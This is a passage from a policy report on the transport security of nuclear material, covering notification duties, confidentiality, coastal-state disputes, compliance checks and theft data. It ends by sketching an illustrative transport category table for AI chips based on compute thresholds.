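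Article 5 requires a party to take appropriate steps to inform other States "which appear to it to be concerned" of a theft or a credible threat of theft, and to inform the IAEA where appropriate. The parties also exchange contact points. If State A's intelligence service heard of a plan to rob the lorry in State B, State A would have to warn State B, even though State B is not a party.

If attackers took the load at sea, States A, F and T would each have this duty, and the Convention does not specify which of them sends the first notice. The written agreement for a Category I shipment should settle the order beforehand. The 2005 Amendment added separate rules for sabotage. A party that suffers sabotage must inform the States likely to be affected by radiation. A party that learns of a credible threat of sabotage in another State must decide on appropriate steps to inform that State.

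The safeguards notice has nothing to do with guards. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, a State notifies the agency before it exports more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the figure is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The 3 kg of uranium-235 in the invented shipment therefore count differently at different enrichments:

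- at 90% enrichment, 3.33 × 0.9² = 2.7 effective kilograms;
- at 20% enrichment, 15 × 0.2² = 0.6 effective kilograms.

With the plutonium, the total is 3.7 or 1.6. Either way, if State A has such an agreement, it must notify the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before the shipper prepares the material for transport. Inspectors can then check the material and seal the packages. This notice does not replace the one to State T, because the IAEA has no duty to pass it on.

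### The notices in order

The following dates are invented. The ship leaves State A on 10 May and reaches State B on 7 June, where the load changes hands on the quay.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 February | State A informs State T of the planned port call and opens talks on guards, weapons and the berth |
| 19 April | Last normal day for State A's safeguards notice, because packing starts on 3 May |
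| 26 April | The carrier tells the receiver to expect the load by ship on 7 June and names the quay |
| 29 April | The receiver confirms that it will be ready |
| 30 April | State A may send a voluntary notice to coastal States along the route |
| 10 May | The load leaves the shipper's facility by road, and the ship sails the same day |
| 24 May | The ship calls at State T's port |
| 7 June | The receiver checks the load and tells the shipper that it has arrived |
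| Any day | A theft or credible threat triggers notices under article 5 |

Only the late-April dates for notifying the IAEA and the coastal States are based on a published number of days. State A informs State T three months ahead because an agreement on foreign armed guards takes time. The IAEA's guide recommends only "sufficient time", and a notice sent a day before departure would count as "in advance" under the Convention.

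### The duty of secrecy

Paragraphs 6.6 and 6.7 of the fifth revision apply Principle L, on confidentiality, to transport. Besides varying times and routes, shippers should limit advance knowledge of a shipment to the fewest people necessary and use special vehicle markings and open communication channels very sparingly. The competent authority decides which details are sensitive, and anyone with access to them should pass a trustworthiness check.

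The limits on markings do not override safety rules, which require radiation labels so that firefighters can identify the hazard. Lorries carrying medical and industrial radioactive sources have similar labels, so a label reveals less about the cargo than the word "plutonium" would.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, even if each is reliable. Suppose each government that receives a notice has a 98% chance of keeping it secret, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is about 6% with three governments and about 26% with fifteen. The 98% is invented, but the example shows why State A would resist sending the full timetable to every country on a long sea route.

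Article 6 of the Convention makes it easier to share information by requiring parties to protect what they receive in confidence and to obtain the sender's consent before passing it on. State B is not a party, so State A must take steps to ensure confidentiality there, most simply through a clause in the written agreement.

The same article also exempts parties from providing information that their national law forbids them to share, or that would jeopardise their security or the physical protection of the material. Read broadly, this exemption could cancel article 4(5), because almost any detail about a plutonium shipment could help an attacker. It therefore seems more reasonable to read it as letting State A withhold details such as the hour of departure, but not the existence of the shipment.

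State A can reconcile notice with secrecy by telling each recipient only what it needs to know, and no earlier than necessary. In February, State T's competent authority needs to know the category, the port and the likely week. The port police need the exact berth and hour a few days before the ship arrives, and the dock workers can find out the day it arrives. Nobody in State T needs to know the road route in State A, where that information would help a thief most.

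A notice delayed for security can also arrive too late for a government to change a firearms permit or train a response force. Sending an early notice with few details and a later one with the exact time avoids most of this problem.

### States that a ship only passes

If the ship crosses the territorial sea of another country, State C, without calling at a port there, State A has no treaty duty to send State C a transit notice. The rule on assurances has the same limit.

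Paragraph 3.6 of the fifth revision appears to go further, because it covers shipments through other States' territory, including their territorial sea. However, its footnote provides that advance notification arrangements should not affect navigation rights under international law. State A may inform State C, but State C cannot make notice a condition of passage.

Coastal States have objected to this for decades. Until the late 1990s they had little information about such cargoes, according to the IAEA's *Coastal and Shipping States Conduct Exercise Simulating Maritime Transport Emergency*. Their requests led to an informal dialogue with the shipping States in the early 2000s, and WNTI's *IAEA Coastal and Shipping States Informal Dialogue* (2019) lists a meeting in September 2019. The most detailed record of the argument is the working group report in the IAEA's INFCIRC/863 (2014). The group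 met seven times from December 2012, and nineteen countries took part, three of them as observers.

New Zealand presented the coastal States' case. Most of them gain nothing from the shipments but would bear the harm from an accident. Fear alone could cause harm, for example if buyers refused fish from the area although no radiation had escaped, and a government that could not answer questions in the first hours would make the fear worse. The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea requires the nearest coastal State to assist a ship that asks for help, whatever its cargo, so State C could have to send a rescue crew to a ship it had never heard of.

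The coastal States also cited the treaties on hazardous and radioactive waste, which require prior notice and consent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because plutonium and fresh fuel are not waste, and because the Joint Convention, the main treaty on radioactive waste, requires the consent of the State of destination and preserves navigation rights.

France, Japan and the United Kingdom replied on behalf of the shipping States, citing the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Convention guarantees freedom of navigation on the high seas and in exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and innocent passage through the territorial sea. It does not oblige a shipping State to disclose cargo, route or schedule. The three States also argued that publicly disclosing key details would increase the threat to the ships. But they accepted that a coastal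 government can reassure its public more easily if it knows about a shipment beforehand, and they were willing to share some information voluntarily and in confidence.

The working group settled on voluntary guidelines for mixed oxide fuel, high-level waste and, where appropriate, irradiated fuel.

| Coastal States' request | Reply of France, Japan and the UK | Agreed guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Notice 10 working days before departure | Acceptable in confidence | About 10 days before departure |
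| Date of departure | Only that a shipment will take place soon | That a shipment will take place in about 10 days |
| Port of departure | General location only | Not included |
| Route | Approximate route | Approximate route, and whether the State lies on it |
| Destination | General area | Country |
| Number of casks, total radioactivity | Refused for security reasons | Type of material and packages only |
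| Plans for emergencies | A matter for the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency | General outline and emergency contacts |
| Promise to stay out of the State's waters | Refused as contrary to the law of the sea | Not included |

The shipping States' refusal in the last row to promise to stay away from the coast is reasonable even apart from the law. A ship might have to approach so that a helicopter could collect a sick sailor, and such a promise would discourage the captain from doing so. The refusal to give the number of casks is also reasonable, since State C does not need that number to organise a rescue.

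The refusal to name the port is harder to defend, because the carrier was willing to publish it. Pacific Nuclear Transport Limited (PNTL) operates the armed ships that take mixed oxide fuel from Europe to Japan. PNTL's *Information disclosure policy for MOX transports* (2013), published a month before the three governments replied, committed the company to naming the port and the ships before they left France. The date, route and approximate arrival time would follow after departure. Timing may explain part of the difference, because PNTL could wait until much less than ten days before departure to name the port. But a coastal government that had promised confidentiality could have been told less about the port than the public.

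The company's definition of departure also protects the most exposed part of the journey. PNTL's *Information Disclosure Relating to MOX Fuel Shipment from Europe to Japan* defines the departure date as the day the two ships leave French or British territory and set out in convoy. By then the road journey and the loading are over. Thieves could do much less with information about two armed ships in the open ocean than with a lorry's timetable.

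The shipping States could probably tell coastal States more than the law requires at little risk. WNTI (2014), the industry's own institute, considers communication essential to public trust in nuclear transport but warns that adversaries could use details of movements to plan an attack. Sharing an approximate sea route and a telephone number would support public trust without helping adversaries much. Few voyages are involved, since only 64 of the 14,545 commercial transits of the Panama Canal in 2012 carried radioactive material, and only two of those were linked to used fuel or its waste.

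### What remains unreconciled

The agreed guidelines are voluntary, and the working group planned no formal review of whether governments follow them. The governments of the shipper, the receiver and the carrier must also agree on what to release, so any one of them can limit what the other two may share. The IAEA's exercise with 17 countries simulated a shipment of vitrified waste and a diplomatic notice sent before it sailed. This tested whether the channel works, but a simulation cannot show how often governments use it.

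A confidential notice is also of limited use for the purpose the coastal States gave. State C's government wants to reassure its public, but it may not mention the shipment until the information is public or something goes wrong. The notice still helps it prepare answers and alert its rescue services. But if a journalist asks about a rumour a week before departure, an honest answer would break the promise of confidentiality.

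Emergency planning also remains in dispute. The shipping States said that PNTL's ships do not depend on expert help from countries along the route. The ships report their position automatically every two hours to a centre that is always staffed, and a trained team in Europe is on call. That is a good answer for a specialised fleet, but the owner of a ship chartered in State F for a single voyage might have no such team.

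For the invented shipment, State C might receive no notice. The voluntary guidelines do not list fresh highly enriched uranium, and they list separated plutonium only when it travels as mixed oxide fuel. IMO's *International Code for the Safe Carriage of Packaged Irradiated Nuclear Fuel* covers plutonium, and ships under the code must report an actual or probable release to the nearest coastal State. State C might therefore not learn what the ship was carrying until after an accident.

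## How compliance is checked and what the record shows

A coastal government that receives no information about a passing ship cannot find out how well the crew protects the cargo, and no international body checks on its behalf. The IAEA can send safeguards inspectors to a reactor, but it has no right to inspect a convoy's guards.

Inspection is a national task. Principle C of the amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* asks each State for an inspection system that covers transport as well as facilities, so that officials can verify whether a shipper keeps to its licence. The competent authority that approved a security plan can watch the loading, travel with the convoy or read the control centre's log afterwards. The Convention does not specify how often the authority should inspect or require it to publish its findings.

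### Reports and review conferences

Article 14 requires each party to inform the depositary, the IAEA's Director General, of the laws and regulations that give effect to the Convention. Some parties have not done so, and the 2022 conference of the parties urged them to report "without further delay". In September 2024 the IAEA General Conference reminded all parties of the duty in the same words.

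A complete file of laws would answer only part of the question, because it would not show whether shippers comply. A regulation that requires two people in every lorry lets the regulator punish a shipper who sends one, but it is not evidence that any given lorry carried two.

Article 16 required the Director General to convene a conference five years after the Amendment took effect. The conference met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, almost a year late, after the pandemic moved preparations online. According to the IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022), 106 of the Amendment's 129 parties took part, and 76 of them gave national statements. Seventeen States bound only by the 1979 text attended as observers, as did seven States outside the Convention, including Egypt, Iran and Malaysia.

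The delegates concluded that the amended Convention, expressly including its annexes, was adequate "in the light of the prevailing situation". Their finding therefore covers the Annex I rule that lets a Category II load travel without escorts, and the category table that never places uranium enriched to just under 20% in Category I. They knew that circumstances were changing, since their document lists "novel advanced reactor technologies" among the relevant developments.

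"Adequate" may mean little more than that few governments wanted to reopen the treaty, so it would be a mistake to read it as an expert verdict on either rule. Case Lackner (2024), of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, writes in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* that most parties had little appetite for a further amendment, partly because many States had still not joined the last one. A finding that the text was inadequate would have created pressure for another amendment.

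Article 16 provides for a review of both the Convention's implementation and its adequacy. In practice, Case Lackner explains, the conference assesses whether the treaty is adequate but not how each party carries it out. Delegates exchanged views on good practices and difficulties, including in transport security, but no government had to account for how it protected its own convoys.

Outsiders could learn little from the meeting. Eleven non-governmental organisations attended, including WNTI, but the session on the protection levels was closed to them. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, notes that the national statements are not public. It quotes a passage from China's statement that lists the country's laws and calls the resulting system "comprehensive and effective", a claim readers cannot check.

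The parties' points of contact probably have more practical discussions at the yearly meeting the IAEA has organised for them since 2015. Governments usually send lower-level officials than they would to a review conference, and parties bound only by the 1979 text attend on equal terms. Case Lackner suggests feeding these discussions into the next conference, holding regional consultations beforehand and hearing non-governmental organisations before governments have fixed their positions. She adds that organisers of any regional groups would have to stress that nobody would review an individual State's performance, so even these deeper discussions would not check compliance.

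The next conference will meet in Vienna in April 2027, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). A majority of the parties requested it, and any later conference will need a new request. Case Lackner would prefer conferences at fixed intervals. She also points to a precedent from 1992, when the parties found the original Convention adequate and, in the same document, asked for international guidance on topics it did not cover. In 2027 the parties could likewise ask for guidance on large loads of HALEU without amending the treaty.

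### Advisory missions

The closest thing to an international inspection is a mission of the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The IAEA assembles a team of foreign experts, who review a country's physical protection against the Convention and the agency's guidance and advise its government. The team comes only if the government asks, and the government is not obliged to take the advice.

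The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and the hundredth went to Zambia in 2023. By then, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, the teams had worked in 60 countries and at the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria. The agency completed five missions in the year to June 2025. At that pace, visiting each of the Convention's 165 parties once would take 33 years. Many parties have too little nuclear material to need a visit soon, but the service is still far from routine inspection.

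A mission can have up to five modules: the national security regime, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material, and information and computer security. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that a follow-up mission to Switzerland covered all five in 12 days and completed a cycle that began with a visit in 2018. Not every mission covers every module, so the total of a hundred missions overstates how many reviewed transport. In 12 days a team can study the rules and security plans and interview the people who run the convoys, but it is unlikely to see a Category I shipment on the road.

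The IAEA announces each mission in a press release, subject to its confidentiality agreements with the host. The 2022 conference encouraged governments to share the good practices that the teams identify, while protecting confidentiality. The secrecy is sensible, but it means the public learns about the good practices and not the defects.

One advantage of the voluntary system is that a government has less reason to hide a problem from a team it invited, and whose report it controls, than from an inspector who could declare it in breach of a treaty. Compulsory inspection suits safeguards because the suspect there is the State itself. In physical protection, the State and the visiting team normally share the aim of protecting the material from a third party.

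The weakness of these missions is that governments choose whether to invite them. A government that neglects its convoys may also fail to ask for advice, so the countries that host missions probably had better-than-average security to begin with. Other governments know least about the countries that have never hosted one.

Peer review of national reports is a middle course between invitation and inspection. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on preventing reactor accidents, write such reports and question one another about them at regular meetings. A similar process for physical protection could leave out routes, guard numbers and the design basis threat but still cover how many transport inspections the regulator carried out and how many found a fault.

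In the invented shipment, State B could host a mission despite being outside the Convention, as long as it is an IAEA member. State A could ask whether State B had hosted one, whether it covered transport and whether State B would share the findings in confidence. A refusal would not show that the convoys were weak, but a recent report would be better evidence than the assurance alone.

### Supplier visits and outside scores

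A supplier can also send its own officials to check. The largest public tally of such visits is in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2011 study of American nuclear material overseas by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. American teams made 55 visits to sites holding this material between 1994 and 2010, and found that the sites met the IAEA's guidelines about half the time.

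That result is worse than the conferences or the press releases on missions would suggest. The teams did not choose sites at random, so the share of all sites that were deficient could be higher or lower than half. A visit counted as a failure if the site fell short of the guidelines, even if a thief could not have got in. The auditors also criticised the agencies for not systematically visiting the countries that held the most dangerous quantities, and for not returning promptly to sites that had failed.

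The visits tested fixed sites, so they are only indirect evidence about convoys. Still, all these countries had accepted a duty to protect the material, and a visitor could easily see a fence that did not meet the guidelines. Escorts are harder to observe because they are on the road for only a few days. There is no obvious reason to think governments that fell short at the fixed sites did better on the road.

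All 55 visits took place before the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. The standard has become stricter since then, so a site that passed in 2005 might fail today.

The best-known independent score is the Nuclear Security Index, which NTI has published since 2012. It ranks countries that hold at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material. Researchers answer a fixed set of questions about each country and weight the answers to produce a score from 0 to 100. Physical security during transport is one of many indicators, which also cover site protection, measures against insider threats, treaty membership and wider conditions such as corruption.

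The researchers rely mainly on published laws, regulations and official statements because the rest is secret, so the transport indicator measures whether a country has rules for convoys. It can identify countries without such rules, which is useful to know before an export, but not countries that fail to enforce the rules they have. A government can also raise its score by publishing an existing regulation, without making its convoys any safer.

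### What the theft figures count

Thefts are more direct evidence of how well protection works than laws or scores. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database records cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control, including theft, loss, smuggling and unauthorised disposal. States report to it voluntarily.

*More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarises the latest factsheet, from March 2026. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those 730, about 400, happened during authorised transport. Over the last decade the share was nearly 70%. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the authorities have not recovered the material in more than 59% of the transport cases, about 240.

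These figures are very weak evidence about shipments of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because most of the cases concern radioactive sources and low-grade material rather than Category I loads. Feder (2026), in *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, reports that most of the lost, stolen or missing items were sources used in industry, medicine or materials analysis. A typical source is a small metal capsule that an engineer takes to a building site to check welds. It can injure people who handle it, but nobody can make a nuclear explosive from it. It may travel in an ordinary van, and a thief who wants the van may not know the capsule is there.

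The IAEA considers 359 of the incidents, nearly 8%, likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. This is a minimum count of deliberate cases, because the motive is often unknown.

The share of thefts that happen in transport has risen slowly. According to the IAEA's factsheet of May 2024, 52% of thefts since 1993 happened in transport, and almost 65% of those in the latest decade. This need not mean that transport has become more dangerous. If thieves stole ten sources a year from vehicles and ten from buildings, and better locks then halved the thefts from buildings, transport's share would rise from 50% to 67%, although the vehicles were as safe as before.

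A theft rate would be more useful than a share. Nuclear News puts shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material at about 20 million a year. The roughly 400 thefts in 33 years average 12 a year, or one in about 1.7 million shipments if traffic was at that level throughout. This is a low rate for goods that mostly travel with ordinary carriers, but it includes only the thefts that governments chose to report.

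Reporting is uneven. *IAEA Says About 55% Of Nuclear And Radioactive Material Thefts Since 1993* (Dalton, 2026) reports that 34 of the 145 participating States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, largely because States sent in older cases. The other 111 may have had nothing to report or may not have looked. The database does not distinguish between the two, so an honest State with a good reporting system can look worse than a careless one.

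The thefts show where light protection fails. Locked vans with one driver deter casual thieves on nearly every trip, but they lose their cargo about a dozen times a year worldwide. This somewhat supports the graded approach, since those losses would be intolerable if the vans carried plutonium.

### Reading a record without Category I thefts

No publicly known theft of a Category I load in international transport has occurred since the Convention entered into force. This could be because protection is good, because there were too few shipments to give many criminals an opportunity, or because governments concealed thefts.

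A simple model shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Let *n* be the number of shipments, *a* the chance that someone attacks a given shipment, *s* the chance that the attack succeeds and *d* the chance that the public hears of a successful theft. If attacks are rare and independent, the chance of a record with no known theft is about

e^(−*n* × *a* × *s* × *d*)

Suppose that attackers target one shipment in 500 and succeed 10% of the time against strong protection and 90% against weak protection. An observer who doesn't know which kind of protection is in place starts by giving each a 50% chance. The table shows how a record without thefts should change that estimate. All the figures are invented.

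| Situation | Chance of a clean record if protection is strong | Chance if protection is weak | Observer's new estimate that protection is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shipments, every theft becomes public | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| 100 shipments, every theft becomes public | 98% | 84% | 54% |
| 1,000 shipments, one theft in ten becomes public | 98% | 84% | 54% |

In the first row, the clean record is good evidence of strong protection, because weak protection would probably have led to a known theft. In the other two rows, it is almost no evidence. Having fewer shipments and hearing of fewer thefts weaken the evidence in the same way, since the formula multiplies the two numbers. An observer who knows neither number cannot tell which row applies.

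For material under full IAEA safeguards, secrecy is probably the least likely of the three explanations. The IAEA learns of most Category I exports through safeguards notices, and a missing container would leave a gap in the receiver's accounts. A government might keep a theft out of the newspapers, but it would have great difficulty hiding it from the IAEA. This argument is weaker for the nuclear-armed States, where safeguards cover only part of the material. It also doesn't apply to failed attacks or missing escorts, which don't show up in the accounts.

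Governments already have, or could collect, data on each unknown in the formula. For *n*, they would need to publish the yearly number of Category I shipments. They could estimate *a* from the number of attempted attacks, foiled plots and cases of suspicious surveillance, although police will miss some of them. An outside body could test *d* by comparing shippers' and receivers' records.

The most valuable figure is *s*, and governments can estimate it without waiting for a real theft. They can run exercises in which a team plays the attackers and count how often the response force arrives before the barriers give way. Unannounced inspections would also help. If officials checked 40 convoys and found every escort in place, the true failure rate would probably be below about 7%, because a higher rate would produce 40 clean checks less than one time in twenty.

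Governments will object that such figures could guide an attacker. This is a strong objection to publishing details of a single route or a recent exercise, but a much weaker one to publishing regional totals five years late without naming countries. PNTL already announces its mixed oxide voyages before they leave, so the existence of shipments is not secret. As a condition of the licence for a particular convoy, an exporter could ask for more than the public gets, including the regulator's inspection results for the last few years.

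## A category table for AI chips

An exporter can ask about inspections of Category I convoys because the governments at both ends agree on what Category I means. There is no such category table for AI chips. A useful one would need a measure that a customs officer can work out from the shipping papers, as with kilograms of plutonium, and thresholds that correspond to some harm.

The harm depends on how people use the chips. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running data through the model and adjusting the weights until the results improve. Training the largest models takes thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months, and the total number of arithmetic operations is a rough guide to the finished model's capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework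 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export rule, states the official concerns that advanced models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyber attacks and mass surveillance.

### What would replace element, enrichment and mass

The nearest equivalents of a nuclear material's element, enrichment and mass are the type of chip, the speed of each chip and the combined speed of all the chips in the shipment.

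Combined speed is the easiest to define. American export controls use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number multiplied. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs 494.5 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays about the same.

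The TPP of a large load runs into the millions, so many writers convert it into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824. A chip with a TPP of 40,000 therefore counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The total for a load with several kinds of chip is just the sum of their H100-equivalents, whereas a load of plutonium and uranium has to be measured in fractions of two different thresholds.

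The type of chip is harder to define. A laboratory can tell plutonium from uranium, but a gaming graphics card does much the same arithmetic as an AI accelerator, only more slowly and with less memory. Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and would count any chip that someone could configure to train or run AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to later research. Scher and colleagues' broader definition may suit an inspector in a data centre, but it would be hard to apply at a port where thousands of consumer products arrive every day.

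American export law sets thresholds for individual chips. The upper tier of its control list covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in larger numbers. A lower tier covers somewhat slower or less dense chips.

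These tiers resemble enrichment levels because they describe the quality of each unit, regardless of quantity. A chip table could count upper-tier chips toward every category and lower-tier chips only toward the lower ones, much as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% never reaches Category I. But it would then share the uranium table's weakness, because no quantity of chips with a TPP of 2,400 would reach the top category, even though about 2,570 of them have the combined speed of 390 H100s.

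### What speed leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but not whether it can get the numbers it needs in time. Two omissions matter most.

The first is memory. A model with 600 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes. It fits in the 640 gigabytes of fast memory on eight H100s but not in the 560 gigabytes on seven, however fast the chips are. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory supplies data, also matters, because a chip that has to wait for data runs below its rated speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this into account in its procedure for notified exports of less powerful chips to restricted countries. Exporters had to report memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and officials looked at whether the bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second.

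The second is the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange results. During training, chips must repeatedly share their updates to the weights, which takes far more bandwidth than running a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference as a control. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside, enough to send text but not to take part in a larger training run.

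Scher and colleagues include both factors in their definition of a cluster. Their limit applies to a set of chips if either its speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, and chips in different places count together if their links carry more than 25 gigabits a second. They still consider speed the most important single measure.

A shipper can state the memory on the papers, but interconnect is hard to include in a transport table because it may not exist until someone installs the chips. A crate of loose processors and a finished rack can have the same TPP, but a thief would need servers, switches and cables to use the processors, and little more than power and cooling to use the rack. Governments accepted a similar gap for diluted plutonium in the nuclear table for the sake of uniformity, and the same reasoning would support a chip table based on speed and memory alone.

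### Thresholds already proposed or used

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their November 2025 paper contains a complete draft treaty, which would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring and prior approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. The treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept together outside a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit would affect very few individuals.

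The American export rule known as the diffusion rule had much higher limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export upper-tier chips to any destination, with exceptions. According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the American law firm Perkins Coie, the rule divided the world into three tiers: the United States and 18 close partners; a group including China and Russia, for which officials would normally refuse licences; and everyone else. The quantity limits applied mainly to the last group.

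| Quantity in the diffusion rule | TPP | H100-equivalents | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shipment under the exception for small orders | 3.2 million | About 200 | The exporter had to notify the bureau above this amount |
| One buyer in one calendar year | 26.9 million | About 1,700 | The exception ended, and further chips needed another authorisation |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | About 50,000 | Officials would refuse ordinary licences above this amount |
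| One approved data-centre company in one country | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The company could not install more |

A government in the middle group could double its country's total by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. These assurances resembled those for nuclear exports, although they were meant to prevent resale and misuse as well as theft. The Trump administration has since rescinded the rule, and its entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, lists it as defunct.

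Other treaty proposals vary even more widely. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three others. One would ban training above 10^25 operations, and the other two would ban it above 10^27. Those two also limit cluster speed, with one requiring a licence from 10^17 operations a second and the other from 10^18, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

These figures are the best available starting point because each reflects a judgement of how much computing power is enough to worry about, although none was designed for deciding how heavily a shipment should be guarded.

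### An illustrative table

The thresholds in the MIRI draft are in operations, while a shipment consists of chips. To convert one into the other, a regulator has to assume how fast the chips work in practice and how long a thief could use them:

number of chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds available)

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works with 8-bit numbers at half its maximum speed, which gives about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Reaching 10^24 in 30 days takes about 390 chips, and reaching 10^22 takes about 4.

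The table below uses these figures as its category boundaries. It is this report's own illustration, not a proposal by any government or organisation. Quantities are for the upper-tier chips on one conveyance, in H100-equivalents, calculated from either speed or memory (80 gigabytes per H100-equivalent), whichever gives the higher number.

| Category | H100-equivalents on one conveyance | TPP | Basis |
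|---|---|---|---|
| I | 390 and above | About 6.2 million and above | Could reach 10^24 operations within 30 days |
| II | Over 16, under 390 | Over 253,184 | Exceeds the MIRI draft's limit for chips outside monitored facilities |
| III | 4 to 16 | About 63,000 to 253,184 | Could reach 10^22 operations within 30 days |
| Below III | Under 4 | Under about 63,000 | Normal commercial care |

A standard server with eight H100s falls in Category III, and so does a lorry carrying two of these servers. A lorry carrying three has 24 H100-equivalents and falls in Category II.

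Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 processors so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Each performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the rack amounts to about 182 H100-equivalents. Measured by its fast memory, about 13.4 terabytes, it amounts to 168 H100-equivalents. One or two racks are therefore in Category II, while three come to 546 H100-equivalents and put the lorry in Category I. A single rack stays in Category II as long as each processor counts as more than 0.22 and less than 5.4 H100-equivalents, so its category does not depend on exact specifications. A later rack with faster processors could reach Category I on its own.

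As with plutonium and uranium, two Category II lots can add up to Category I. One GB200 rack (182 H100-equivalents) and 27 of the eight-chip servers (216) total 398 H100-equivalents.

The boundary at 390 looks more precise than it is. It changes with the share of their maximum speed that the chips achieve, called utilization, and with the number format:

| Format and utilization | Time for 16 H100s to reach 10^22 | Time for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 | H100s needed for 10^24 in 30 days |
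|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30% | 24 days | 6.7 years | 1,300 |
| 16-bit, 50% | 15 days | 4 years | 780 |
| 8-bit, 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years | 390 |
| 8-bit, 80% | 4.6 days | 1.3 years | 240 |

Scher and colleagues call their assumption, the third row, realistic but optimistic. A thief with improvised equipment would probably do worse, and a table based on the first row could start Category I at 1,300. The number format matters because the draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, while TPP gives it half the weight of a 16-bit one.

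The choice of 30 days matters as much. A 10-day period would put the boundary at about 1,170 chips, and a 90-day period at 130. If governments worried only about runs above 10^25 operations, as in one of the other proposals, the boundary would be 3,900 chips at 30 days. If they worried only about runs above 10^27, it would be 390,000 chips, more than any conveyance could carry, so no shipment would fall in Category I. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the top threshold by a factor of a thousand. The experts who chose 2 kg of plutonium also had to use judgement, but within a much narrower range set by physics.

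### Time in place of critical mass

Fissile material cannot sustain a chain reaction below a minimum mass, however long its owner waits, whereas a smaller number of chips can usually complete the same run by taking longer. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 11,700 chip-days, which could be 390 chips for 30 days, 100 chips for 117 days or 39 chips for 300 days. The chips must still have enough memory to hold the model.

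This weakens the case for sharp boundaries. A gang that steals half the plutonium it needs for a weapon must steal again, but with half a Category I load of chips it could do the same training in twice the time. Sharp boundaries can still be justified, though. The nuclear thresholds are also administrative lines, well below the quantities that the IAEA considers significant for a weapon. Slower training also gives the police more time to find the chips, ten times as much if the thief needs 300 days instead of 30.

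Police probably could not use that time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw around 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. A data centre of 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. A stolen load of 390 would be well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Investigators would have to rely on informants, sales records and luck, which makes preventing the theft more important.

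The table also covers only training. A thief could use a stolen rack the same day to run a model with published weights, and no threshold measured in operations accounts for that risk. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated its earlier finding that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the military and intelligence services of certain countries, and it controlled individual chips for those destinations. A government with the same concern about theft might want some protection for a single server, and the illustrative Category III would give that server only the lowest level.

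### Thresholds that move

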